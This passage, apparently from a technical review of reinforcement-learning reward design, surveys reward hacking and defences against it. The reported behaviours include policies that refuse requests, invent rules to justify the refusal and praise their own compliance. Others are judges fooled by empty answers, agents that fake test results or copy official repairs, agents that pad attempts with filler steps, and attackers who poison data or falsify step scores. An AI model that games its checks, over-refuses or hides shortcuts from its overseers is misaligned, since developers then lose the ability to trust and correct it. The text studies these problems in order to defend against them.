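In ordinary GRPO, outsiders can't submit answers, but they may supply some of the tasks. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by poisoning less than 2% of the training data, without changing the program that checked the answers or reducing performance on ordinary tasks.

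### Judges that pass empty answers

The attacker in Blagoev and colleagues' study had to submit correct answers because the reward depended on a known result or a set of tests. If an LLM judge assigns the outcome label, an incorrect answer may also pass.

When one of their training runs collapsed, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered that the judge was passing answers that contained no solution, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of phrases that normally introduce a solution. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, passed them even though it was given the correct answer.

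They then gave a range of judges ten answers with no content, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and stock opening phrases. The table shows how often some judges passed these answers on a set of questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Blank answer | Average of the ten | Highest of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 76.8% | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49.7% | 51.4% | 70.5% |
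| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.8% | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.0% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, retrained | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A larger judge wasn't necessarily safer, as the two Qwen models show. The rates also varied between question sets, and o1 passed one of the empty answers 10.8% of the time on a different set.

The last row shows the effect of a simple remedy. Zhao and colleagues labelled the first sentences of 20,000 solutions as wrong answers and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples for the judge. These sentences usually only announce what the solution will do. The retrained judge didn't become too strict. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

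Asking a judge to reason before its verdict helped a lot against planted phrases, but not reliably against empty answers. Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the two answers, worked better against empty answers.

### Which weaknesses a policy finds

Such tests show what a judge accepts, but a policy can only learn to exploit a weakness if it happens to produce the right kind of answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a number that they call *exposure*:

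exposure = N × p × f

A pattern's exposure is the expected number of false passes it receives per update, N × p × f. N is the number of answers the policy writes per update, p is the share of its answers that show the pattern before training, and f is the share of answers with the pattern that the judge wrongly passes. With 256 answers per update, a pattern that appears in 0.5% of answers and is wrongly passed 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2. A pattern that appears in 4% of answers and is wrongly passed 40% of the time has an exposure of 4.1, so the policy should exploit it first, even though the judge is much better at rejecting it.

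Lyu and colleagues tested this with 14 patterns of empty or deceptive answers to mathematics problems. Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never produced such answers on its own (19 times in 174,760), so they fine-tuned it to produce each pattern at a chosen low rate, then trained it with GRPO using only a judge's verdict as the reward. The policy developed exploitation in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge passed most often came first in only six of those runs, and the pattern the policy produced most often came first in only two.

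Fixing one weakness at a time didn't help much. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a fixed rule, and the policy exploited a different one each time. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern that had previously appeared first, exploitation began only 10 and 20 updates later. They had correctly predicted the new pattern in three of the four runs.

A judge's accuracy on normal answers poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge that was 97.9% accurate in all three runs, but they exploited the 93.3% accurate judge it was developed from in only one.

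Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where passes are rarer and so receive larger advantages. The vulnerable judges initially passed about a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. An undeserved pass therefore received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. Outcome labels are also least informative on hard problems, so a developer who keeps sampling in the hope of a rare success gives the judge more chances to pass a wrong answer.

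The results come from one small policy and problems with whole-number answers. Policies that hadn't first learned the patterns didn't exploit the judge within 300 updates, so the experiment is better evidence of which weakness comes first than of how common the problem is. Newer judges also differ. Of two open models released in 2026, one accepted a single meaningless symbol on 84.7% of problems, while the other accepted each of the test answers at most 1.5% of the time.

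An agent's false claim to have finished the task may be more dangerous than a blank answer. Agents make such claims without any special training, so their probability, p, starts higher, and the policy would need fewer updates to discover that a judge accepts them.

A better judge can also change the exploit without ending it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with judges that scored each whole response from 0 to 9, then checked the results with a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. When the judges scored without reasoning first, the training reward rose but the stronger model's scores eventually fell, which revealed the reward hacking. When the judges reasoned first, the stronger model's scores rose too.

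But the second group of policies had learned to exploit both judges, so a developer who used the second judge to check the first would have missed the problem. These policies refused requests, invented a rule that justified the refusal, and then praised their own compliance with it. One such 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative-writing test graded by GPT-4.1.

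### The safety case for supervising the process

Long before these experiments, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) that AI developers should avoid optimising for outcomes. They wrote it for Ought, which was building the research assistant Elicit. In their view, a measure of outcomes can't fully distinguish a good result from one that merely looks good. As systems become more capable, corrupting the measurement may become easier than doing the work, and training would then favour corruption. They call process supervision "safety by construction" because people would trust a system by understanding what each part does and why it should work, as engineers did with the plan for unfolding the James Webb Space Telescope.

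Stuhlmüller and Byun want people to divide a task into parts that make sense individually and to judge each part without looking at how well the whole worked. Step scores alone don't meet this standard. Monte Carlo estimation, for example, scores each step by the outcomes of attempts that continue from it, so a policy that learned to corrupt the outcome check would get high scores for the steps that led to the corruption.

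The Ought essay also acknowledges a weakness in its argument. Training a whole system on its results nearly always improves the developer's chosen measure, and systems trained this way replaced more structured ones in image recognition and language processing. One reader objected that the people who maintain a system would face strong pressure to train it this way too. Another suggested that limited human supervision might do more good if it went toward specifying the outcome better.

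The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the case for process supervision to agents. When only the final state counts, an agent can call a search tool, ignore the results and guess the answer, or write code that produces the expected test results without solving the problem. The survey recommends rewarding individual tool calls and proving mathematically that code is correct. It also blames brittle tests and rule-based checkers, whose faults would remain even if each step had its own score. The recommendations summarise other researchers' proposals, which the survey doesn't compare experimentally.

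### Approval without later rewards

Some reward hacks need several steps, such as disabling a check and exploiting its absence later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), that removes the incentive for such hacks.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step t gets credit for its own reward and for everything that follows:

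rₜ + γ · rₜ₊₁ + γ² · rₜ₊₂ + …

where γ discounts later rewards. Under MONA, it gets credit only for

rₜ(immediate) + rₜ(approval)

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps whose usefulness the overseer can foresee.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns 1 for any valid set of tests, and the overseer adds 0.2 if the tests are thorough. The program earns 0.6 on average with thorough tests, but always earns 1 with trivial ones. Without discounting, thorough tests lead to a total of 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8 and trivial tests to 1 + 1 = 2, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on that step's reward, which is 1.2 for thorough tests and 1 for trivial ones, so it favours thorough tests.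 Both methods use the same rewards, and the overseer doesn't have to recognise that trivial tests are a trick.

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in three simplified environments.

| Environment | Intended behaviour | Multi-step hack |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write thorough tests, then code that passes them | Write correct but trivial tests that almost any code passes |
| Loan applications | Rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide | Hide the nationality in the rewritten text and use it in the decision |
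| Grid world with a camera | Score with one block | Block the camera, then score twice |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the hack in each environment, and MONA didn't. In the programming environment, the model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but wrote better code, as measured by a separate set of high-quality tests. The method also worked with fairly noisy approval. The first two environments used language models but had only two steps per attempt, and the longer grid-world tasks used much simpler agents. The results demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how well it would work for an agent that makes 40 tool calls.

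MONA works only if the overseer approves each action without seeing what it led to. When Farquhar and colleagues let approval depend on outcomes, multi-step hacking could return. MONA therefore can't use several sources of step scores, including Monte Carlo estimation and *OpenClaw-RL*'s judgments of the user's next reply.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, made in 2016. Expert players first took it for a mistake and later considered it brilliant. An overseer would have disapproved of the move, and MONA would not have credited it for the later win. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, because these can do only limited damage, and regard it as preparation for much more capable ones.

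MONA removes an agent's incentive to set up a later hack, but it doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. An agent can still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad action is useful, and an outsider can still mislead the overseer into approving an action the outsider wants.

### Granularity or the checker

The empty answers suggest that the judge was the problem. Zhao and colleagues nearly eliminated the weakness by retraining the judge, which still gave a single label per answer. Dividing the feedback into steps wouldn't have been enough, because Tiwari and colleagues' policy earned undeserved reward from a process reward model with the same kind of opening sentence.

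Whether a checker can detect a harmful step that doesn't affect the result depends mostly on what it reads. A program that checks only the final database can't detect an email to an outside address. A judge that reads the whole attempt might detect it, and so might a program that checks the list of outgoing messages, even if either one gives only a pass or a fail.

Reading every step doesn't guarantee detection, though. Boisvert and colleagues gave their poisoned retail data to four guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content. The one that detected the most malicious examples caught only 7.8% of them, and it also flagged 51.8% of the harmless examples because ordinary retail tasks are full of addresses and card numbers.

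MONA's advantage comes from not passing later rewards back to earlier steps, rather than from finer feedback. The ordinary reinforcement learning in the same experiments also used step rewards, and it still produced multi-step hacks. When Rahman and colleagues kept the judge fixed and added step scores, the policy also learned to exploit the reward by changing the number of steps. These results suggest that most of the vulnerability to exploitation comes from the checker and its inputs, although none of the experiments varied the checker and the granularity of feedback separately in a long agent task.

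The granularity of feedback matters more once a checker has found something wrong. If a judge flags the outside email in rollout A and fails the whole attempt, the group has no success left and the policy learns nothing from its only correct refund. If the judge instead leaves A's pass in place and subtracts 2 from the advantage of the email step alone, that step falls from +1.5 to −0.5 while the refund stays at +1.5.

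## Reward designs that limit manipulation

Step scores are most dangerous when they can outweigh a correct outcome label. In the refund example, one false score raised the advantage of B's $14 refund from −0.5 to +0.25. Some reward designs prevent this by limiting when step scores count or the direction in which they can change the update. Others protect the checks and people that supply the scores.

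### Step scores only when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* uses the process reward model's step scores only when every rollout in a group fails, and they then replace the outcome advantage. It ignores the step scores if every rollout succeeds, and if a group contains both successes and failures, it trains with ordinary GRPO.

In that case, each step gets credit for its own score and for those of all later steps in the same rollout:

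cᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + xᵢ₍ⱼ₊₁₎ + … + (score of the last step)

Aᵢⱼ = (cᵢⱼ − c̄) / s

Here xᵢⱼ is the score of step j in rollout i, and c̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of c over all steps of all rollouts in the group.

In the corrupted refund example, A succeeded, so the gate stays closed and B's refund keeps its advantage of −0.5. The attacker could falsify all 16 step scores without changing the update. To make the $14 refund more likely, the attacker would have to flip an outcome label, which would raise the recorded success rate.

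The protection disappears if A fails too. Suppose the correct score of every step is 0 and the attacker again changes the score of B's refund to 1. Then c is 1 for B's first three steps and 0 for the other 13 steps in the group. The mean is 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.40, so B's refund gets an advantage of about +2.0. The formula of Zhao, Cao and Hu with a process-reward weight of 0.5 would give it +0.75. The gate therefore makes a false score harmless in mixed groups but increases its effect when every attempt in the group fails.

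Failed groups are common on hard tasks. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got no reward on 45.6% of MATH, a set of competition problems, and on 82.9% of a harder set. One pass of GRPO training lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%. An attacker who can corrupt the process reward model would do best to target behaviour on tasks that the policy can't yet solve.

The policy can also exploit the scores in failed groups. *VeriGate* includes a proof that the advantages stay the same if every c in a group increases by the same amount or is multiplied by the same positive number. The paper presents this as protection against a common kind of reward hacking. But the proof doesn't cover a model that overrates every step, which raises c more in longer attempts because c is a sum over steps. A policy may therefore still gain from adding filler steps when all its attempts fail.

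The experiments used mathematics problems. The table shows the average accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks after different kinds of training.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, outcome only | 26.6% |
| Product of the step scores as the only reward | 10.0% |
| Product of the step scores, with the gate | 26.7% |
| Step credit as above, without the gate | 21.7% |
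| Step credit as above, with the gate | 27.8% |

The gate made a large difference with both kinds of step score. The full method beat outcome-only training by much less, 3.0 points over GRPO and 1.2 over Dr. GRPO. *VeriGate* reports an improvement of about 20% over GRPO, which is the average of the relative gains on the six benchmarks. Most of that comes from one benchmark, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 42.0% to 43.6%.

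A separate test measured how closely the policies had adapted to the process reward model that trained them. A policy trained on the product of the scores, without the gate, averaged 0.51 from that model and 0.03 from a second process reward model. The gated policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, so it had apparently learned fewer tricks that worked only on the model that trained it. But both policies answered fewer than 2% of the problems correctly, so the test doesn't show that the gated policy's higher score from the second model came from better mathematics.

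The gate's main drawback is that it discards step scores in mixed groups, where they could have corrected the credit for individual steps. For example, B's careful authentication still gets −0.5.

### Step weights that can only lower credit

*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory on a family of models for scientific work, describes a rule that applies in mixed groups. Each step has a process weight w between −1 and 1, and its advantage is

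- w × A, if the rollout's outcome advantage A is positive
- A, if the outcome advantage is zero or negative.

An annotating program lowers the weight of steps with definite errors, such as malformed output, invalid tool names or arguments, and repeated or failed tool calls. Steps with no recorded fault keep their full advantage. The program also marks attempts that end because they hit a length or turn limit. These marks don't change the outcome label.

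The rule can penalise a bad step even when the result is good. Suppose A issues the right refund but also repeats a tool call for no reason. With w = −1 for the repeated call, that step's advantage changes from +1.5 to −1.5, while the refund keeps its +1.5. The same weight would work for an email to an outside address if the annotating program could recognise one.

Process weights can't raise the advantage of B's refund, because B's outcome advantage is negative and the rule leaves it at −0.5. If all four rollouts fail, every advantage is zero, whatever the weights. So as long as the outcome labels are correct, a false process weight can't give a step a higher advantage than the outcome alone would.

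An attacker can't use weights of this kind to reward a failed attempt directly, but can still use false weights to suppress good behaviour. A weight of −1 on A's correct refund would change its advantage from +1.5 to −1.5, while B's wrong refund would stay at −0.5. The update would discourage the right amount more than the wrong one.

They also give B no credit for its careful authentication. A policy may learn to avoid difficult tool calls because failed calls lose credit even in successful attempts. *Intern-S2-Preview* reports rising rewards on coding, terminal and general tasks, but those results come from the complete training system, so they don't isolate the effect of the process weights.

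### Rewarding only valid attempts

A gate can also check whether the agent produced a valid attempt without help from the *harness*, the software that executes its tool calls and returns the results. When an agent writes a malformed call, many harnesses return a message explaining the error and let the agent continue. If the attempt then succeeds, training reinforces the malformed call along with the rest of the attempt.

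Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to repair software and gave a reward only to valid attempts:

reward = 1, if the attempt is valid and the tests pass; otherwise 0

A valid attempt must end with an explicit submission. The harness stops the attempt immediately and gives no reward if the agent writes a malformed call, repeats a call, or reaches its limit on turns or text.

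The test used 160 tasks that the model had solved at least once in four attempts. Training repeated these tasks many times, so a model trained with a sound method should eventually have solved nearly all of them.

| Reward check | Success on the training tasks |
|---|---|
| None | Rose to about 70%, collapsed by the 11th pass |
| Tool call after parsing | Reached 74.5%, began to collapse at the 42nd pass |
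| Model's raw output as well | Stayed around 80%, peaked at 87.3%, no collapse |
| Raw output, with repairs to the training system | 95.8% on average over passes 200 to 230 |

The first gate checked parsed calls. It failed because parsers, which turn the model's text into tool calls, often repair malformed text before anything else processes it. The gate let through six of 13 kinds of malformed turn, and the policy's formatting errors gradually became more common. A check on the raw output rejected all 13. Repairs can also change the action. When a call contained the same parameter twice, the parsers kept the second value, which turned a command to list files into one to delete a folder.

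This kind of gate prevents the policy from getting credit for work the harness did, which is a small but persistent problem. It does not detect harmful actions that are correctly formatted. The gate is also strict, because a correct repair gets no reward if the agent wrote a single malformed call on the way.

In later training runs, Liu and colleagues gave malformed attempts a reward of −1 and kept 0 for valid attempts that failed. This distinction helps when no attempt succeeds. Suppose three rollouts are valid but fail and one is malformed. If all four get 0, the policy learns nothing. If the malformed one gets −1, subtracting the mean of −0.25 leaves −0.75 for that rollout and +0.25 for each of the others (this method doesn't divide by the standard deviation). The policy learns the format, but the update also slightly encourages whatever the three failed attempts did. The negative reward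 also helps when a developer penalizes length. Without it, an agent could score higher by stopping early with a malformed call than by making a long, valid attempt.

### Protecting the outcome check

All three gates rely on the outcome label, so a weak outcome check weakens them too. Liu and colleagues examined 17,861 software-repair tasks whose tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the official repair, which is usually all that training datasets require. A language-model agent then wrote plausible but wrong repairs and ran the tests on them. A wrong repair passed for 5,351 tasks, or 30%.

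The researchers strengthened the tests for 4,909 of these tasks and compared training on the old and new tests for 4,889 of them, keeping everything else about the tasks the same. After 200 updates, the policy trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of the problems in a separate benchmark. The policy trained with the original tests solved at most 55.5% in its first 350 updates.

The training results showed the opposite. After 250 updates, the policy trained with the original, weaker tests had fully mastered 40.9% of its tasks, meaning that all eight rollouts in a group passed, compared with 29.0% for the policy trained with stronger tests. The weaker tests probably counted many wrong repairs as successes. Most of the paper's comparisons use one training run per method, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap appeared at every checkpoint compared.

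Strengthening tests doesn't help if the agent can find the answer. In many repair tasks, the project's version history includes the official repair, and an agent with internet access may be able to download it. Liu and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter model 60 attempts at benchmark tasks with both the history and the internet available. It passed 39, but an audit found that 19 attempts had used a shortcut. When the researchers removed the history and blocked the network, it passed 30 and the audit found no shortcuts.

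These protections can fail without any visible error. In an earlier training run, the step that removes the version history was missing for 240 updates. The team now checks that no trace of the history remains, which is safer than assuming the removal command worked. Blocking the network also makes some legitimate tasks impossible to grade because their tests need a connection, as was the case for nine of the 500 problems in one benchmark.

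*Intern-S2-Preview* uses similar protections. The agent can't see the grading tests, and the system restores the original test files after the agent stops, so editing them doesn't affect the grade. The system also records failures of the grading software separately, so that a crash in the grader can't count as a success.

### Penalties for forbidden actions

Software can often detect a forbidden action more easily than useful progress. A program can detect a refund issued before authentication but may not be able to tell whether a question to the customer was helpful. Li and Shi therefore recommend using step feedback mainly for penalties. In their method, RLVP, fixed rules score each action based on the action itself and the state just before it. A forbidden action gets a penalty, and an action that meets an outstanding requirement gets a credit. The outcome label remains a separate part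 of the reward.

The method was tested on TerminalBench, where an agent completes tasks by entering commands in a working computer system. Rules flagged destructive commands, such as those that delete a database. The table shows averages and standard deviations over five training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Measure | Outcome and rules | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 9.7% ± 6.0 | 12.2% ± 7.6 |
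| Violations per attempt | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Productive actions per attempt | about 13 | about 4 |

Violations fell by 82% without the agent doing less. The difference in completed tasks was well within the variation between runs. But the model completed so few tasks that the experiment can't show how much the rules would hinder a capable agent. A stronger agent might sometimes need an action that a crude rule forbids, or might find a harmful command that the rules don't cover.

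The full method reduced harmful behaviour just as clearly in simpler customer-service and system-administration tasks. Agents trained only on outcomes broke a rule in nearly every attempt, while those trained with the full method almost never broke one and kept a high success rate. This held for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

Li and Shi derive four rules for designing penalties:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check. "Refund before authentication" qualifies, but "no progress in this step" doesn't, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking none.
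2. Keep the outcome label as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the proper action, such as authenticating the customer.
4. Make sure that the policy sometimes takes the proper action early in training, and that it can't fake that action.

For the fourth rule, training starts with a few scripted examples of correct behaviour. In one test, an agent could change a protected file only after reading another file and requesting access. The untrained model never did this, even when its instructions included the rule, so there was no correct behaviour for the credit to reinforce. Every method based on rewards alone failed completely. After a single scripted example was added, the agent succeeded on every new task of the same kind.

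Credits can bring back some of the filler that penalties discourage. In a software-repair experiment, Li and Shi gave an 8-billion-parameter model credit for running tests and editing files. By the end of training, the model ran about 8 tests per attempt in one training run and 13 in the other, but it still repaired almost nothing. Li and Shi interpret the change as better engineering discipline, and repeated errors and untested edits did become less common, but they acknowledge that the extra tests are partly due to the reward. Because success stayed near zero, we can't tell from this experiment whether the extra tests were useful or just filler.

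*Lean4AgenticRL* warns of agents that rerun tests to look persistent. It limits the tool-call term of its reward to −1 or 0, so extra calls can't earn a bonus. An agent can also avoid the −1 by making no calls, so another part of the reward has to give it a reason to use its tools.

### The inaction trap

If the reward consists only of penalties for breaking rules, an agent that does nothing gets the highest possible score because it breaks none. Li and Shi call this the *inaction trap*.

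Researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write formal mathematical proofs, which a program checks step by step. When the only training signal was a penalty for invalid steps, the success rate fell to almost zero in all three runs. The model could avoid the penalty by not attempting a proof. When the researchers added a reward for progress, the success rate still collapsed in two of three runs but reached 100% in the third. All runs that used only rewards and no penalties kept learning.

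Adding an outcome label doesn't immediately stop penalties from favoring inaction. Suppose four refund attempts all fail. In one, the agent does nothing and gets no penalty. In two, it issues a refund without authentication and gets −1 each time. In the fourth, it does this and also repeats a refused request, and gets −2. The penalties have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.82, so the idle attempt gets an advantage of +1.22. The outcome label can't counteract this until at least one attempt succeeds. A credit for authentication gives the policy a reason to act before then.

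Rewarding a model for following rules unrelated to success can be harmful even when the reward also includes an outcome label. Li and Shi trained a model on the airline version of the customer-service benchmark by Yao and colleagues. General rules, such as one requiring confirmation before certain tool calls, soon led the model to avoid those calls. Using rules from the airline's own policy and reducing the rule-based reward early in training prevented this collapse.

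The better rules still didn't beat outcome-only training. With rules against forbidden changes, the average training reward rose from 0.10 to 0.35 over 20 rounds, while outcome labels alone raised it from 0.09 to 0.50. Rules can exclude changes the airline doesn't allow, but several allowed changes may remain, and only the customer's request determines which is right.

An attacker can also turn penalties into rewards if the algorithm normalises them within a group. In the refund example, suppose the attacker falsely reports violations at the refund steps of A, C and D but not B. The scores are −1, 0, −1 and −1, which normalise to +1.5 for B. With a weight of 0.5, B's refund again gets −0.5 + 0.75 = +0.25, as it did when the attacker faked a single positive score. This attack needs three false reports instead of one, and an audit of the flagged steps would expose them.

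Subtracting the penalty from the step's advantage after the comparison prevents this manipulation. The advantage of B's refund then stays at −0.5, because the absence of a penalty doesn't raise it. False penalties can still suppress the correct refund, as false process weights can.

### Fixed rules or a model as judge

A developer could ask a language model to find violations instead of writing rules to detect them. Li and Shi compared the two approaches in customer-service tasks, using a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and the same model as the judge. Both approaches penalised violations in the same way and gave no credits.

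| Source of penalties | Correct flags | Violations found | Violations per attempt | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 100% | 100% | 0.38 ± 0.44 | 33% ± 47 |
| Same model, still training | 94% | 100% | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0% |
| Same model, frozen | 94% | 100% | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0% |

The judge missed no violations, yet the policy learned almost nothing from its penalties. Li and Shi attribute this to the 6% of its flags that were wrong, since freezing the judge made no difference. They call the fixed rules decisive in every run, but the results seem less consistent than that, because a mean of 33% with a standard deviation of 47 is what one fully successful run and two complete failures would produce. The comparison favours the rules, but three runs are too few to show how large their advantage is.

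In the airline tasks, the model recognised failures better than the rules did. It scored 0.63 on a measure that penalises both missed failures and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, while the rules scored 0.23. When the researchers used its judgments as the training reward, the policy's success fell to zero. A judge may therefore be useful for flagging attempts for human review even when its judgments make a poor reward. These experiments didn't include a larger, separate judge, which might have made fewer mistakes.

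Some developers do not score a model's private reasoning, because a model penalized for mentioning a shortcut there may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

Fixed rules cover only what their writers anticipated. A rule that requires authentication would penalise D's refund if it checked that the customer was the right one, but it would accept B's $14 refund. Rules also take work to write, though in orderly environments the work may be modest. On a set of file-handling tasks, Li and Shi replaced their handwritten rules with three general ones, based on the system's error codes and on whether each tool reads, changes, checks or submits something. Training was almost as efficient.

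### Scores from several sources

When step scores come from outside firms or many annotators, a developer can compare the sources with each other. Averaging their scores may not limit manipulation, however, if the averages are then normalised. Suppose three firms score the refund steps in four rollouts. Two honest firms give every refund step a 0, and a dishonest one gives rollout B's refund a 1. The averages are 0, 0.33, 0 and 0, and B's normalises to +1.5, just as a full score of 1 would. B would still get +1.5 if the dishonest firm had only 1% of the total weight.

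Taking the median does help, because the median of 0, 0 and 1 is 0, so the false score has no effect. Another solution is to normalise each firm's scores separately before combining them. With equal trust in the three firms, B's normalised score would be 0.5. At a process-reward weight of 0.5, its refund would get an advantage of −0.25 instead of +0.25. Lowering the trust in the dishonest firm would then bring the advantage closer to −0.5.

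A developer can decide how much to trust each source by having people check a sample of steps and measuring how often the source agrees with them. Consistently careless or dishonest sources will lose influence, but this check may miss sources that lie only in rare situations, like the annotators with a secret trigger word in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. The sample therefore has to include situations that an attacker would want to influence, such as refunds for a particular seller's products.

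Training separate scorers on labels from different annotators can provide a mathematical limit on manipulation. Suppose a developer divides the annotators into five groups, trains one scorer on each group's labels and uses the median of the five scores. Each dishonest annotator can corrupt only one scorer. If at most two scorers are corrupt, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest scores, whatever false labels the attacker chooses, even if the attacker watches the training and adapts.

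The guarantee requires five scores for every step, and each scorer learns from only a fifth of the labels. Even with the guarantee, the attacker can move the median between the honest scorers' scores when they disagree, and normalisation can magnify a small movement. Separating the annotators also does not protect against a false price on a product page that all five scorers read.

### Which design closes which exploit

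The table also includes four designs that address other weaknesses: lowering the process-reward weight over time, potential-based shaping, taking the minimum step score, and MONA, which gives an action no credit for later rewards.

| Design | Exploit it closes | Exploit it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step scores only in failed groups (*VeriGate*) | False step scores when at least one attempt succeeds | False scores and filler when every attempt fails | No step credit in mixed groups |
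| Process weights on positive advantages (*Intern-S2-Preview*) | Rewarding a bad step in a failed attempt | Suppressing good steps; faults without a rule | No help when every attempt fails |
| Reward only for valid attempts (Liu and colleagues) | Credit for malformed calls that the harness repairs | Harmful actions in the right format | A correct result with one malformed call earns nothing |
| Stronger tests and an isolated workspace | Wrong repairs that pass; copied answers | Faults that the new tests also miss | Work on each task; some tasks become impossible to grade |
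| Penalties with an outcome label (Li and Shi) | Listed harmful actions that don't affect the outcome | Unlisted actions; inaction when attempts rarely succeed | Lower reward than outcome-only training on airline tasks |
| Median of separate scorers | False scores from a minority of sources | False information that all scorers read | Several scores per step; less data for each scorer |
| Lowering the process-reward weight over time | Exploits that develop late in training | Exploits learned before the weight falls | The developer has to choose the right time |
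| Potential-based shaping | Collecting rewards by going back and forth | Errors in the outcome check | No signal for GRPO if it adds up the shaping rewards |
| Minimum step score | Padding with extra good steps | Empty or one-sentence answers | One mistaken low score can decide the result |
| MONA | Setting up a hack that pays off later | Persuading the overseer to approve a bad action | No credit for good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand |
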